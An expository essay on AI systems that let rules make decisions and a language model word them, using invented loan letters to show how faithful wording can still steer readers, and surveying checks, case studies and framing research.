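# Separating what an AI decides from how it phrases things, and whether this holds as models grow more capable

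## What separating the decision from the wording means

In some AI systems, fixed code, usually a set of written rules, decides an outcome, and a language model then puts it into words for the person it concerns. A bank, for example, can use lending rules to decide whether an applicant gets a loan and a language model to write the letter. Rules make the decision predictable and open to inspection, whereas nobody can fully predict or inspect a language model. The language model writes the letter because it writes fluently, while text produced by rules is usually wooden.

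In such a system, the rules make the decision and the model only writes the letter to the applicant. The applicant never sees the rules and acts on what the letter says. How much the separation limits the model's influence is therefore an open question, as is whether the answer changes as models improve. A more capable model should copy the interest rate correctly more often, but it may also be better at persuading applicants to sign.

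### Language models and rule engines

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, which leaves it with a fixed set of numbers. At each step, it uses these numbers to compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A procedure called decoding then picks one, often with a random draw. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of "Harry", which a model might continue with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another, even though the probabilities are the same both times. Engineers can also choose a decoding procedure that involves no randomness.

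A rule engine works from readable statements such as "if these conditions hold, this follows". A lender might write the rule "if monthly debts exceed 40 percent of monthly income, refuse the loan". The engine checks the rule against the applicant's figures, draws the conclusion, and keeps the chain of facts and rules behind it as a proof. It can't use a sentence like "I lost my job in March but I start a new one on Monday" until somebody turns it into facts.

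Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways of coupling the two. In one example, a clerk asks whether the company can pay an invoice. The model turns the question into a request that the rules can process. The rules return a verdict with its proof, and the model phrases the verdict for the clerk. The model and the rules communicate through an explicit record, which the system validates.

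The *decision layer* is the part of a system that determines the outcome. The *wording layer* is the language model that turns the outcome into text for a person. The decision layer passes the wording layer a *decision record*, which is structured data containing the outcome, the reasons for it, and any amounts and options.

A decision layer can be a neural network instead of a set of explicit rules. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that picks the next step in supporting a student. Its decision layer is a network that stays fixed after training and scores five possible actions, including a call from a tutor, a reminder and no action. The system takes the action with the highest score.

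Designers also draw the line in different places, so "the model only handles the language" can refer to quite different amounts of language. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a proposal for grading language-model output in finance, recommends that the model interpret requests, code compute anything with a single correct answer, and a human make the final decision. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments, a symbolic engine computes which conclusions follow, and templates write the text of the interface. The language model answers questions about the scenario and translates plain-English requests into candidate formal statements, which the user sees in their exact form before the tool applies them.

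### Why designers want the split

Two people with identical finances should get identical answers from a bank, and so should one person who applies twice. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* points out that a fixed function does this automatically, since the same input always yields the same output. An institution subject to privacy law or internal audits can then reproduce any past decision. Text is harder to reproduce. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) used fixed code to compare language models' answers and decide whether to act on them. An auditor can replay each decision from its record, although the hosted service that ran the models did not reproduce their text.

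Auditors usually want a system to reach the same decision whenever the inputs are the same, and they also want to see the reasons for it. A frozen neural network is perfectly repeatable but gives no reasons. With readable rules, a bank can show a regulator exactly which condition an applicant failed.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a different reason for separating decisions from wording. They worry about capable systems whose aims nobody can determine by inspecting their internals, and one response is to keep such systems from making important decisions. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, argues that society should give consequential tasks to "open agencies", which combine human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out the work, rather than to a single opaque agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026)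 similarly contrasts integrated agents, which take over more of the control themselves, with bounded services, which supply forecasts or plans inside a process that humans control. A model that only writes letters about finished decisions is an extreme case of a bounded service.

Some researchers have sketched a more ambitious version in which a language model translates a situation into a formal planning language, a conventional search program chooses the actions, and the model translates the plan back into English. But the search program's constraints must also be written formally, and nobody has a formal definition of harming a person.

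Much alignment theory from before language models assumed that an AI's decision process would be separable from its picture of the world. Researchers could isolate the process and connect it to a different body of knowledge. They could also read it, because it would be far shorter than the knowledge it worked on. Commentators have since remarked that language models turned out differently. Training mixed whatever does the deciding with the knowledge in the same network, so nobody can remove the deciding part and leave a model that only writes. A designer has to create the separation outside the model, using fixed code. The model in the wording layer is still a whole model, including whatever it absorbed in training about selling, reassuring and warning.

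### "What to say" and "how to say it"

People who built text-generating programs drew much the same distinction decades ago. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, a pipeline in which one module chooses the content ("what to say", or strategic generation) and later modules plan and produce the sentences ("how to say it", or tactical generation). In Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale's 2000 textbook, the program likewise fixes the content before it plans the text. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (Mannekote, 2023) describes a similar standard pipeline for dialogue systems, in which a policy module picks the next move in the conversation and a separate module writes the sentence.

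The decision is separate from the wording only if the later stages leave the content unchanged, and Reiter claims in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* that they do. In his account, sentence planning joins sentences, replaces names with pronouns and adds connecting words without changing the information. For example, two sentences about Sam's high blood pressure and his low blood sugar become one sentence about both. But another of his examples changes the meaning slightly. "If Sam goes to the hospital, he should go to the store" becomes "he should also go to the store", and the "also" presents the store as an addition to something, which the original does not.

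Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, describes a weather program that his company wrote for Britain's Met Office. Its rules detect that the chance of rain stays under 5 percent, classify the day as dry, find a place for that fact in the forecast, choose the phrase "staying dry" and tidy the grammar. He argues that a neural network that goes straight from the data to the forecast has to make all the same choices, but they are hidden. He also mentions a mixture in which rules find the insights and a neural model selects and expresses them. The neural model then decides which facts reach the reader, which the older pipeline did in its content stage.

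Researchers disputed this division from early on. The same *Survey* reports that some systems spread a single task across both stages. It also describes a "generation gap", in which an early choice has consequences that show up only later. For example, a sensible order of sentences may turn out to be ambiguous once the program has written them. Some builders gave up the pipeline and had their programs plan content and wording together.

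An early program called PAULINE shows how much a text can change when only "how to say it" varies. Hovy (1987) gave it a record of about 120 elements describing a student protest at Yale, from which it produced more than 100 versions that differed in style and slant. In the neutral version, students "built a shantytown". In one hostile to the protesters, a "small number" of students "took over" the plaza "in order to force" the university to sell its investments. Hovy notes that the ideas of confrontation and coercion are not in the original record. PAULINE inferred them because its operator had set it to write with that slant. A language model has no comparable setting that shows its slant, and its text can be slanted without anyone having asked for it.

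### One loan, three letters

Take an invented case. A bank's rules approve an application, and the decision layer hands over this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Outcome | approved |
| Amount | €10,000 |
| Interest rate | 6.9% a year, fixed |
| Term | 48 months |
| Payment insurance | optional |
| Price of the insurance | €18 a month |
| What the insurance covers | repayments for up to 12 months of illness or unemployment |

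The bank requires every letter to contain all of this except the last line, which the model may use or leave out. The model could then return a plain letter:

> We have approved your loan of €10,000 over 48 months at a fixed rate of 6.9% a year. Payment insurance is optional and costs €18 a month.

It could equally return a letter about protection:

> We have approved your loan, and you can protect it. If illness or unemployment stops your income, payment insurance can cover your repayments for up to 12 months, for about 60 cents a day. This cover is optional. Your loan is €10,000 over 48 months at a fixed rate of 6.9% a year.

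Or a letter about cost:

> We have approved your loan of €10,000 over 48 months at a fixed rate of 6.9% a year. You do not need payment insurance to take this loan. If you add it, you will pay €864 more over the 48 months.

*Fidelity* means that the text matches the decision record, without adding, dropping or changing anything that matters. All three letters meet this standard. Their prices agree too, since €18 a month comes to €864 over 48 months and to roughly 60 cents a day. A letter would fail if it gave the rate as 9.6%, left out "optional" or added "we recommend". Fidelity is also separate from repeatability. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which examines explanations of credit risk written by a language model, states that "Determinism is not fidelity", since a model may give the same wrong text every time.

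The letters differ in what the record does not specify. Only the protection letter mentions illness and unemployment, a difference in *selection*. It also puts the insurance before the loan's terms and has more words about it than about the loan, which are differences in *order and emphasis*. Giving the price as 60 cents a day or as €864 is a difference in *framing*, the way a text presents the same fact, because both figures describe the same amount.

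*Strength of claim* is subtler, because changing a few words can make a faithful statement unfaithful. In the protection letter, the insurance "can cover" repayments. "Will cover" would promise more, perhaps more than the insurer would honour. In the cost letter, "You do not need payment insurance to take this loan" is true. Without its last four words, it would be advice about the applicant's life, which nothing in the record supports.

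*Influence* is the change in what readers believe or do that comes from the choice of wording, with the decision record held fixed. Measuring it takes at least two wordings. The bank could send the protection letter to a random half of a group of approved applicants and the cost letter to the other half. The influence on purchases would then be

P(buys insurance | protection letter) − P(buys insurance | cost letter).

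Suppose 30 in every 100 readers of the protection letter bought the insurance, against 20 in every 100 readers of the cost letter. The wording would account for ten extra sales per hundred letters, yet checking the letters against the record would reveal no mistake. The plain letter is not a neutral baseline either, because giving the price by the month is also a choice. The bank's rules leave the insurance to the applicant, so if the wording changes what applicants do, the model has influenced their decision, though not the bank's.

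*Coverage* is the share of a task's decisions that people can write as rules. For loan applications, it is easy to write rules about income limits and debt ratios, but hard to write one that determines whether an applicant's explanation for two missed payments is believable. If rules can settle 90 of every 100 applications, coverage is 90 percent, and the other ten go to a person or a language model. If they go to a language model, the model both makes the decision and words it, so the two are no longer separate for those applicants.

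Choices of wording are decisions too, and the bank can turn some of them into rules, for example that the loan's terms come first and that the price always appears both per month and in total. Each such rule moves a choice out of the wording layer. Reiter warns that writing rules for a large text generator is a daunting amount of work. Hovy, in *Language Generation*, expected the problem of guiding a generator through its options to take the longest of any in the field to solve, because someone has to specify a text's effect on its reader as well as its content. Handschuh and colleagues recommend fixed templates when the audience and the wording are known in advance. A bank that kept adding rules would eventually have a form letter too, and would no longer need the language model.

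## How systems keep decisions out of the language model

A system's *wording freedom* is the set of different texts it would accept for one decision record. With a form letter, the language model writes nothing and the system accepts only one text. If the model writes the whole letter and nobody checks it, the system accepts any text, including the plain, protection and cost letters from the loan example and a letter with the wrong interest rate. Most real systems fall between these extremes.

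The most that a language model's choice of wording can change readers' behavior is the difference in behavior between readers of the two accepted texts whose effects differ most. Accepting fewer texts can lower this maximum but never raise it, so any check on the text could in principle limit the model's influence, although the checks engineers have built so far mostly catch mistakes.

### Requests, receipts and five requirements

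All thirteen patterns in Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue use the same mechanism, built in their own rule engine, FrameX. A rule issues a request, for example to phrase a decision. A program alongside the engine calls the model and stores the answer as a set of dated facts, called a receipt. Other rules then read the receipt and determine whether to accept anything in it.

Five requirements hold for every pattern:

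1. The engine treats the model's text as data and never runs it unchecked.
2. The system keeps each answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that an auditor can replay the run.
3. Rules decide which statements count, which step comes next and when the task is complete.
4. Rules accept a statement because of evidence that code can check, such as a quotation that really occurs in the source. The model's stated confidence doesn't count.
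5. A failed call, a malformed reply, a judgement of "unclear" and a fact that the rules don't know remain four different results.

Breaking the fifth requirement can reverse a decision. Handschuh and colleagues examined the code of one system and found that a function outside the rules edited the model's verdicts before the rules were applied. If the model didn't respond, the function recorded a "yes". The system then applied its rules correctly to something that nobody had established. A bank with the same bug could approve a loan because of a network fault and still produce a valid proof for the decision.

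None of the five requirements limits how persuasive an accepted text may be.

### From a template to an unchecked letter

With a fixed template, a person writes the sentences once and code fills in the amounts. The bank could still adopt the protection letter as its template and send that sales pitch to every applicant. But a regulator can read the template, and it stays the same from one applicant to the next.

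The pattern "Model Selects, Rules Write" leaves a small part of the work to the model. Suppose an applicant to a master's programme asks which documents she needs and what the application costs. Code splits the regulations into numbered passages, the model returns the numbers of the passages that answer the question, and code prints those passages word for word. Code rejects any number that isn't on the list. For the fee, the model receives only the topic, "the application fee", and not the amount. It writes the words before and after the amount, and code inserts "CHF 250" between them. Code rejects the model's words if they contain a digit.

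The model never sees the fee, so it can't mistype it. It can still pick an irrelevant passage or change what the fee means with the words around it. The test checks only for the digits 0 to 9, so "We have waived the usual fee of" followed by "CHF 250" would pass.

A team at Hack Apertus, an October 2026 hackathon, measured a weaker version of this pattern, in which the model was given the facts and code checked them only afterwards. The team's program wrote civil-protection alerts using Apertus, an open language model, and code filled in the official term for the hazard. With a model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99 percent of 120 alerts, compared with 45 percent when the same model translated freely. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 98 percent when code filled in the term and 71 percent when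 it didn't, so the method helped the larger model less but still improved its results. Some of the free translations that failed this strict word-for-word test may have been accurate paraphrases.

In "Model as Translator", the model receives the decision and writes the whole sentence, and a program checks that the sentence contains the decision word. If the rules produce "admitted", the reply must contain that word. But "not admitted" also contains it, so a letter rejecting a successful applicant would pass. Handschuh and colleagues point out this problem and suggest that the model also return the decision word in a separate field, which code can compare exactly. This confirms that the model returned the right decision, but the sentence could still contradict it.

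A *read-back check* lets the model write free text, then has a second model extract the facts from the finished letter alone. Code compares those facts with the decision record. The reader has to be a different model or use a different prompt, because otherwise it tends to repeat the writer's misreading. Another hackathon team used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reader and cut the number of instructions with a changed meaning from about 96 to about 4 out of 2,078 (4.6 to 0.2 percent). Handschuh and colleagues took this result and the figure for the alerts from result files in the teams' code repositories, without rerunning either experiment. They have not built the read-back check in FrameX.

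At the far end, the model gets the record and an instruction to stick to it, and whatever it writes goes to the reader.

### The loan letters under each check

The table below shows how seven letters do on the three checks that involve a model. The first three are the faithful letters from the loan example, and the other four each contain a mistake. We assume that code supplies every value in the record for the first check, including the word "optional", and that the second reader reads each letter correctly for the last check.

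| Letter | Words around hidden values | Decision word | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter | passes | passes | passes |
| Protection letter, "about 60 cents a day" | fails | passes | passes if code converts the price |
| Cost letter, "€864 more" | fails | passes | passes if code converts the price |
| Rate given as 9.6% | cannot occur | passes | fails |
| "Optional" left out | cannot occur | passes | fails |
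| "We recommend the insurance" added | passes | passes | fails only if the reader looks for additions |
| "We have not approved your loan" | passes | passes | fails |

The decision-word check does not stop any of these letters. It would catch a letter that said "declined" or omitted the outcome, but it does not check anything about the insurance.

The second reader is much better at catching mistakes, but how well it does depends on the form it fills in. If the form asks only for the outcome, amount, rate, term and insurance terms, it has no field for an added recommendation, and the comparison misses it. One hackathon team tested whether each text followed from the other. A letter with a recommendation fails that test because the record contains no recommendation. The protection and cost letters pass, as they should, because they are accurate. To stop the protection letter, the bank would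 have to set a limit on how much a letter can mention illness, and the record contains no such limit.

Hiding the values is the only check here that limits the model's influence on the reader. A model that doesn't know the price can't restate it as cents per day or a total over four years, and the digit test rejects any number it makes up, so the bank controls how the letter frames the price. The model can still write most of the protection letter, such as "If illness or unemployment stops your income, payment insurance can cover your repayments for up to", with gaps for the 12 months and the monthly price. It also still chooses what to include and emphasize, unless code sets the order of the sentences and their maximum length.

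### What working systems leave to the model

Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, has offered this kind of split as a product since February 2026. Its customers define an agent in Agent Script, a language that mixes ordinary code with prompts, and Salesforce advises them to write a decision as code whenever code can express it. In its example of a bank transfer, code checks the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. The list of actions the model can call omits the command that moves the money until every check has passed, so no customer can talk the model into using it before then. If the balance is too low, code calculates the shortfall and an alternative, leaving the model a role that Salesforce calls "purely presentational".

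A customer who exceeds the transfer limit can send the maximum, split the payment or ask support for a higher limit. The model presents these options, and it can make one seem easy and another a nuisance. Salesforce intends some variation in presentation, since it lists "adapting tone and messaging to user context" among the model's jobs.

Salesforce recommends enforcing business rules in code that runs after the model's reply. But the platform skips that code when a developer marks an action's output for direct display, so a check on the wording placed there would not run.

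*An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (Messi, Pärn and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype at New York University Abu Dhabi that answers questions about indoor air and temperature in wording adapted to the reader. Code compares each sensor reading with a published limit and gives the model the verdict. The developers added this separation because the model had invented limits and read scales backwards when it assessed the readings itself. Users say whether they are an occupant, facility manager, researcher or executive. Their role determines the answer's vocabulary, length and detail, how it describes the verdicts, and whether it recommends actions the user didn't ask about. For every role, code ensures that the answer includes any measurement over its limit. An occupant and an executive therefore get the same verdict on the same room, though perhaps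 only one of them is advised to act on it.

Researchers have used the same arrangement in programs that write sleep reports and programs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy. In the Diplomacy programs, a planner picks the moves and a language model writes the messages.

### When the model reads as well as writes

In many systems, a language model also fills in the fields that the rules use. A loan applicant might write, "I lost my job in March but I start a new one on Monday." If the model records her as unemployed, she fails a rule that requires a job and is refused the loan. If it records a job with a start date, she may meet the same requirement. The system applies the rules correctly in both cases, but the proof attached to the decision lists only rules and facts, so it doesn't show that the model's reading settled the outcome.

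*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tests a system of this kind. A language model converts a written policy into formal logic once. For each question, another model then fills in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a conventional solver works out the answer. On airline baggage fees, three of the four open-weight models tested reached 94 to 100 percent accuracy this way. With the whole policy in the prompt instead, the best of the four reached 38 percent. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 61 percent with the solver and 1 percent without it. All four are well behind the leading commercial models, which would probably do better unaided.

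The researchers also rewrote every question in six ways, including a cheerful version, a frustrated one and one with misleading context. The best model's accuracy fell from 100 to 98 percent with the solver, and from 38 to 27 percent when it worked from the prompt alone. The solver always gives the same answer for the same facts, so every lost point came from the reading step, where a customer's tone or a stray detail occasionally changed the facts recorded.

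Income tax was much harder. All four models scored exactly 31 percent with the solver, despite their very different sizes. The bigger models should have done better if reading were the main obstacle, so the more likely cause is the translation of the tax rules into logic. Nair and colleagues mention known gaps in some of their translated policies.

In a telephone-triage system by Handschuh and colleagues, rules choose the next question for a caller and a model judges whether the caller has answered it. With 14 simulated callers, the system was right in 243 of 280 runs, fewer than the 274 that a model got right working alone. But the system's structure made the errors easy to find. By reading the recorded verdicts and reasons, the researchers traced them to one recurring misreading in the judging step. After they corrected it, the system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with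 new callers.

A language model can also make results worse when it overrides rules that already work well. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that extracts machine failures from maintenance orders. The model tended to trust the label "Preventive" and classify genuine wear as planned work. When the model was allowed to override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data, and the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 82.1 to 75.0 percent. The designers then restricted the model to fields that the rules had left blank, where it filled in 8 actions and 5 symptoms correctly and got 2 of each wrong. The orders were synthetic, and the rules might do worse on the messier language of real ones.

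One way to guard the reading step is to require the model to quote its source and have code check that the quotation exists. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood. Handschuh and colleagues classify "plausible but wrong" as an error that no check of the reply alone can detect. Checking quotations can also lower accuracy. One 8-billion-parameter model copied quotations so badly that the check rejected correct values, and accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 60 percent for the model alone.

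They can also turn the reading back into plain language and compare it with the original. When a person asks the question, Handschuh and colleagues regard showing her this back-translation as the main safeguard. The loan applicant would see "You are currently unemployed" and could object. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested an automatic version, in which one model judges whether a sentence states the rule that another model extracted from it. The check found 94.6 percent of 650 planted errors. With the help of some fixed checks, it found 24 of 31 real extraction errors and sent about a tenth of all sentences to a person for review. Real errors seem harder to spot than planted ones, probably because a model makes them where the text itself is ambiguous.

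### Decisions that resist rules

Some rules are easy to write but still leave the decision to the model. Nair and colleagues tested a set of workplace-conduct rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Adding a formal-logic solver did not help, as the models scored 93 to 97 percent with it and 95 to 96 percent without it. The researchers explain that "the extraction step must make the judgment call", because the only difficulty is deciding whether a described situation counts as a violation, and the model does that while extracting the facts.

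This makes coverage harder to measure. The bank could write a rule to refuse the loan if the explanation for the missed payments is not believable, and then report that rules cover every application. But the model would fill in the field "believable", so it would still decide the cases that the rule is supposed to cover. An accurate count of coverage includes only the decisions whose inputs somebody can establish without that kind of judgement.

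Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) gives a simple procedure for deciding which parts of a summary to leave to the model. The engineers were building a tool to summarise the logs of industrial shifts. They listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the log. More than half were, including times, severity levels and the operators' descriptions, and code now copies those values. The model still fills in the fields that need interpretation, such as what type of event a condition was and whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift. In the first version, where the model wrote everything, none of the summaries contained all the required sections. After the split and several fixes, the summaries of all 15 synthetic test logs did. The test didn't measure whether the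 model was right that a problem was over, which is what the next crew most needs to know.

Even where rules could make the decision, someone still has to write them, and language models are not yet reliable at that. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 turn Dutch environmental law into the decision tables that tell citizens whether they need a permit. The Dutch government already uses tables that experts wrote by hand, so Graus could compare the two versions on the same inputs. Across the 58 decision models he could test this way, the answers agreed 51 to 53 percent of the time on average. When he counted only the best of five attempts at each, a third matched the official version completely and half matched it at least 90 percent of the time.

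A generated decision table can look right and still be wrong. One generated decision model, for notifications about wind-turbine noise, closely resembled the official one in structure but agreed with it on only 30 percent of inputs. The generated structures were least faithful for laws with long sentences. The experiment used a language model that is no longer current, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so newer models may do much better. Graus thinks human review would remain necessary however well a model scored, because the tables carry legal authority. Short policies are easier to turn into rules. When Handschuh and colleagues asked a language model to write a rule for a single sentence about expense receipts, all five runs ended with a rule that passed every hidden test, two of them after one correction.

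For cases that the rules leave open, Handschuh and colleagues recommend asking the model for an assessment and passing it to a human officer as a note that "decides nothing". This formally keeps the decision away from the model, but the note's wording may still sway the officer, just as a letter's wording may sway an applicant.

### Cost, and the pull towards a single model

Keeping decisions out of the language model takes money and effort, and it doesn't always improve accuracy. Handschuh and colleagues report several cases in which a model alone did as well as the combined system. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the combined system, and took a third of the time.

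They also looked at when the split becomes worthwhile. In their simulated intake interviews, the system had to ask a series of questions and apply a rule to each answer. With up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its prompt got at least 58 of 60 interviews right, and the combined system got all 60. The model alone fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 at 96. Of those 50 errors, 45 were on the unsafe side. The two approaches cost about the same at these lengths. The split also did better at compiling complete lists from many documents. Asked for exact lists from 100 agreements, a model alone at a low effort setting got none of six right, while the combined system answered all ten of its questions correctly. But reading the agreements into the database cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents a question, so the expense makes sense only for someone with many questions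 or a strong need for exact answers.

These thresholds are specific to particular models and change over time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers repeated each of the seven questions it had missed ten times, and it was wrong all 70 times. Within about a month, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. GPT-5.4 went from 96.6 to 100 percent on a set of insurance questions in the same period, and also matched the researchers' rule engine on 20 questions designed to be difficult.

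A manager who reads these results could reasonably ask why the company maintains a rule engine at all. Specialists have to write and update its rules, and it covers only part of the caseload, so the company has to run a model for the rest anyway. As the model improves, it handles more of the remaining cases well, and the rules look increasingly like an expensive check that usually gives the same answer as the model. The case for dropping the engine therefore gets stronger each year, even if nobody ever decides that the separation was a mistake.

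Simpson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. If accuracy can rise overnight without notice, it can also fall, so a company that tested its system in March doesn't know whether the results still hold in April. A rule engine gives the same result until somebody edits the rules. Simpson and colleagues sell such an engine, and its perfect score on their 225 questions means only that its answers matched the rules they had written. If those rules misstate the law, the engine will consistently misapply it. They acknowledge that the uncertainty has moved into the writing of the rules, which people can at least review before anyone relies on them.

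Other reasons for the split don't depend on accuracy. Some organisations must show a proof for each decision, and some actions, such as a transfer above the limit, must never happen, even if the model is usually right. Others need to run a small model on their own machines. In one comparison by Handschuh and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model was good enough when used with the rules, but no model of up to 70 billion parameters was good enough without them.

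A bank that lets one model both decide on a loan and write the letter also loses its means of checking the letter. It can ask the model for a record of the decision, but that record comes from the same model as the letter. If the two match, the bank knows the model was consistent, but not whether the applicant should have got the loan.

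## Why two accurate wordings of one decision can lead to different choices

The protection letter and the cost letter both match the decision record, yet one may lead more readers to buy insurance. One explanation is that readers are careless and react to the tone without noticing that the facts are the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions should lead to identical choices, so a person who chooses differently is making an error. Another explanation is that readers treat the wording as evidence of what the writer knows and thinks, which is often reasonable when the writer is a person.

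### What a choice of words gives away

A doctor can tell a patient that 85 percent of people survive a treatment for at least five years, or that 15 percent die within five years. Describing the same fact in logically equivalent ways is called *equivalence framing*. People rate the treatment more highly when they hear the survival figure.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that choosing differently under two logically equivalent descriptions is an error only if the descriptions are also *information equivalent*, meaning that the patient can't infer anything relevant to her choice from which one the doctor picked. She usually can, because doctors don't pick at random.

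Suppose that doctors mention survival 80 percent of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one, and 40 percent of the time when it is worse. (These figures are invented.) A patient who starts out thinking that either is equally likely should raise her estimate that the treatment is better to 67 percent when she hears about survival, and lower it to 25 percent when she hears about deaths. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality* (2008), give the general rule. If C is some relevant background fact, and "A" and "B" are two equivalent descriptions, then

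P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

"85 percent survive" and "15 percent die" have the same logical implications, but the patient also learns which one the doctor said. The two wordings therefore give her different information.

The argument depends on speakers choosing their words in predictable ways. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some people had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 percent of the people with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 percent of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than they expected.

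Listeners draw inferences from which wording a speaker chooses. In a study by McKenzie and Nelson, people read about a new treatment with either "50 percent survival" or "50 percent mortality". Those who read about survival were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients. Sher and McKenzie also tested listeners who didn't know what the experiment was about. They gave each participant a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then set down either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Both cups held the same amount after pouring, but people asked for a half-empty cup more often set down the one that had started full.

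A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, with the same number of successful projects, and report on the team to a manager. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to describe its record as a success rate. A manager who hears a success rate can therefore reasonably take it as a mild recommendation.

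None of this proves that such inferences cause the change in choices, but Leong and colleagues tested that in 2017. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and valued him more in the first case. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots, guessing lower after reading "made". Each member of a third group read both figures for the player, together with one estimate from the second group. They valued the player more when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect, even though nobody had framed the player's record for them.

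In a second experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. The same people were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of a medical treatment, so their resistance came from background knowledge rather than a general ability to resist framing.

Speakers often don't know why they chose one wording over another. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, showed people a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then a picture of a half-filled one. After the nearly empty glass, 52 percent called the second glass "half full", compared with 33 percent after the nearly full one. Nobody whose choice fitted this pattern mentioned the first picture when asked for a reason. Language models learn from text written by such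 speakers, so they have very probably picked up some of their habits.

Other habits make a speaker's choice of wording less informative. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* (2021) examines a tendency to name the larger part of a whole. A doctor who says "85 percent survive" may only be naming the bigger number, in which case the patient should infer little from the doctor's choice to mention survival rather than death.

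The theory is also less secure for choices between a safe option and a gamble. In a well-known example, one program saves 200 of 600 people for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programs and asked them to present the options to a committee. Among those who preferred the safe program, 81 percent described that program by the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. This difference suggests leakage, but most participants mixed the two frames when they described the gamble, whereas the standard experiments use one frame for both options. McKenzie and colleagues still regard the leakage explanation as unproven for such choices.

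### When the speaker is a language model

McKenzie and colleagues asked people whether a patient should let herself be influenced by a doctor who says "80 percent cured" rather than "20 percent remain sick". Just over half thought this would be in her interest. Hearing arguments for or against this view made no significant difference.

But a doctor knows how other treatments perform. A language model that receives only the decision record has no information about whether €18 a month is a good price in this market, or whether this applicant is likely to fall ill. If it writes "you can protect it", the applicant may infer that somebody at the bank looked at her case and thought that she should, though nobody did. That inference would be sensible if a person had written the letter, but here it is false. Comparing the letter with the record can't reveal the false belief, because the letter never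 states it.

The model might also know something relevant from its training, such as what similar insurance usually costs, and choose its words accordingly. The applicant's inference could then be correct, but she would be acting on the model's opinion of the insurance, which the split was supposed to keep out of the decision.

Wording can change a choice even when it reveals no extra information. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people often have no exact preference. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no precise price above which she would refuse it. If payment insurance is worth between €12 and €25 a month to an applicant, neither buying nor refusing it at €18 is a mistake, and a sentence about illness may decide which she does. Both kinds of influence can therefore occur without any irrationality on her part, but the model's wording still determines what she buys.

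### Hints, and defaults that look like advice

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey things they don't say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them by being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an unstated meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called an *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher recommending a student for a philosophy job writes only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with something better to report would have reported it.

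The cost letter works in a similar way. "You do not need payment insurance to take this loan" is true, and the record supports it. But a reader may wonder why the bank mentioned this and conclude that the insurance is a poor deal. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to ground beef. "75% lean" may imply that beef is typically less lean than this, and "25% fat" that it is typically less fatty, and shoppers may take those implications into account.

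Whether a checker should treat such hints as part of the text depends partly on an unsettled question in the philosophy of language. Researchers usually think listeners infer the information about what is typical from context. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers what would follow for theories of meaning if the line between what words mean and what listeners infer were less clear. If "25% fat" partly *means* "fattier than usual", a letter with a comparable phrase makes a claim that isn't in the record, so it fails on fidelity. If the reader only infers it, the letter is faithful, and the problem is its influence on the reader's choice. A practical checker would need to look for both problems.

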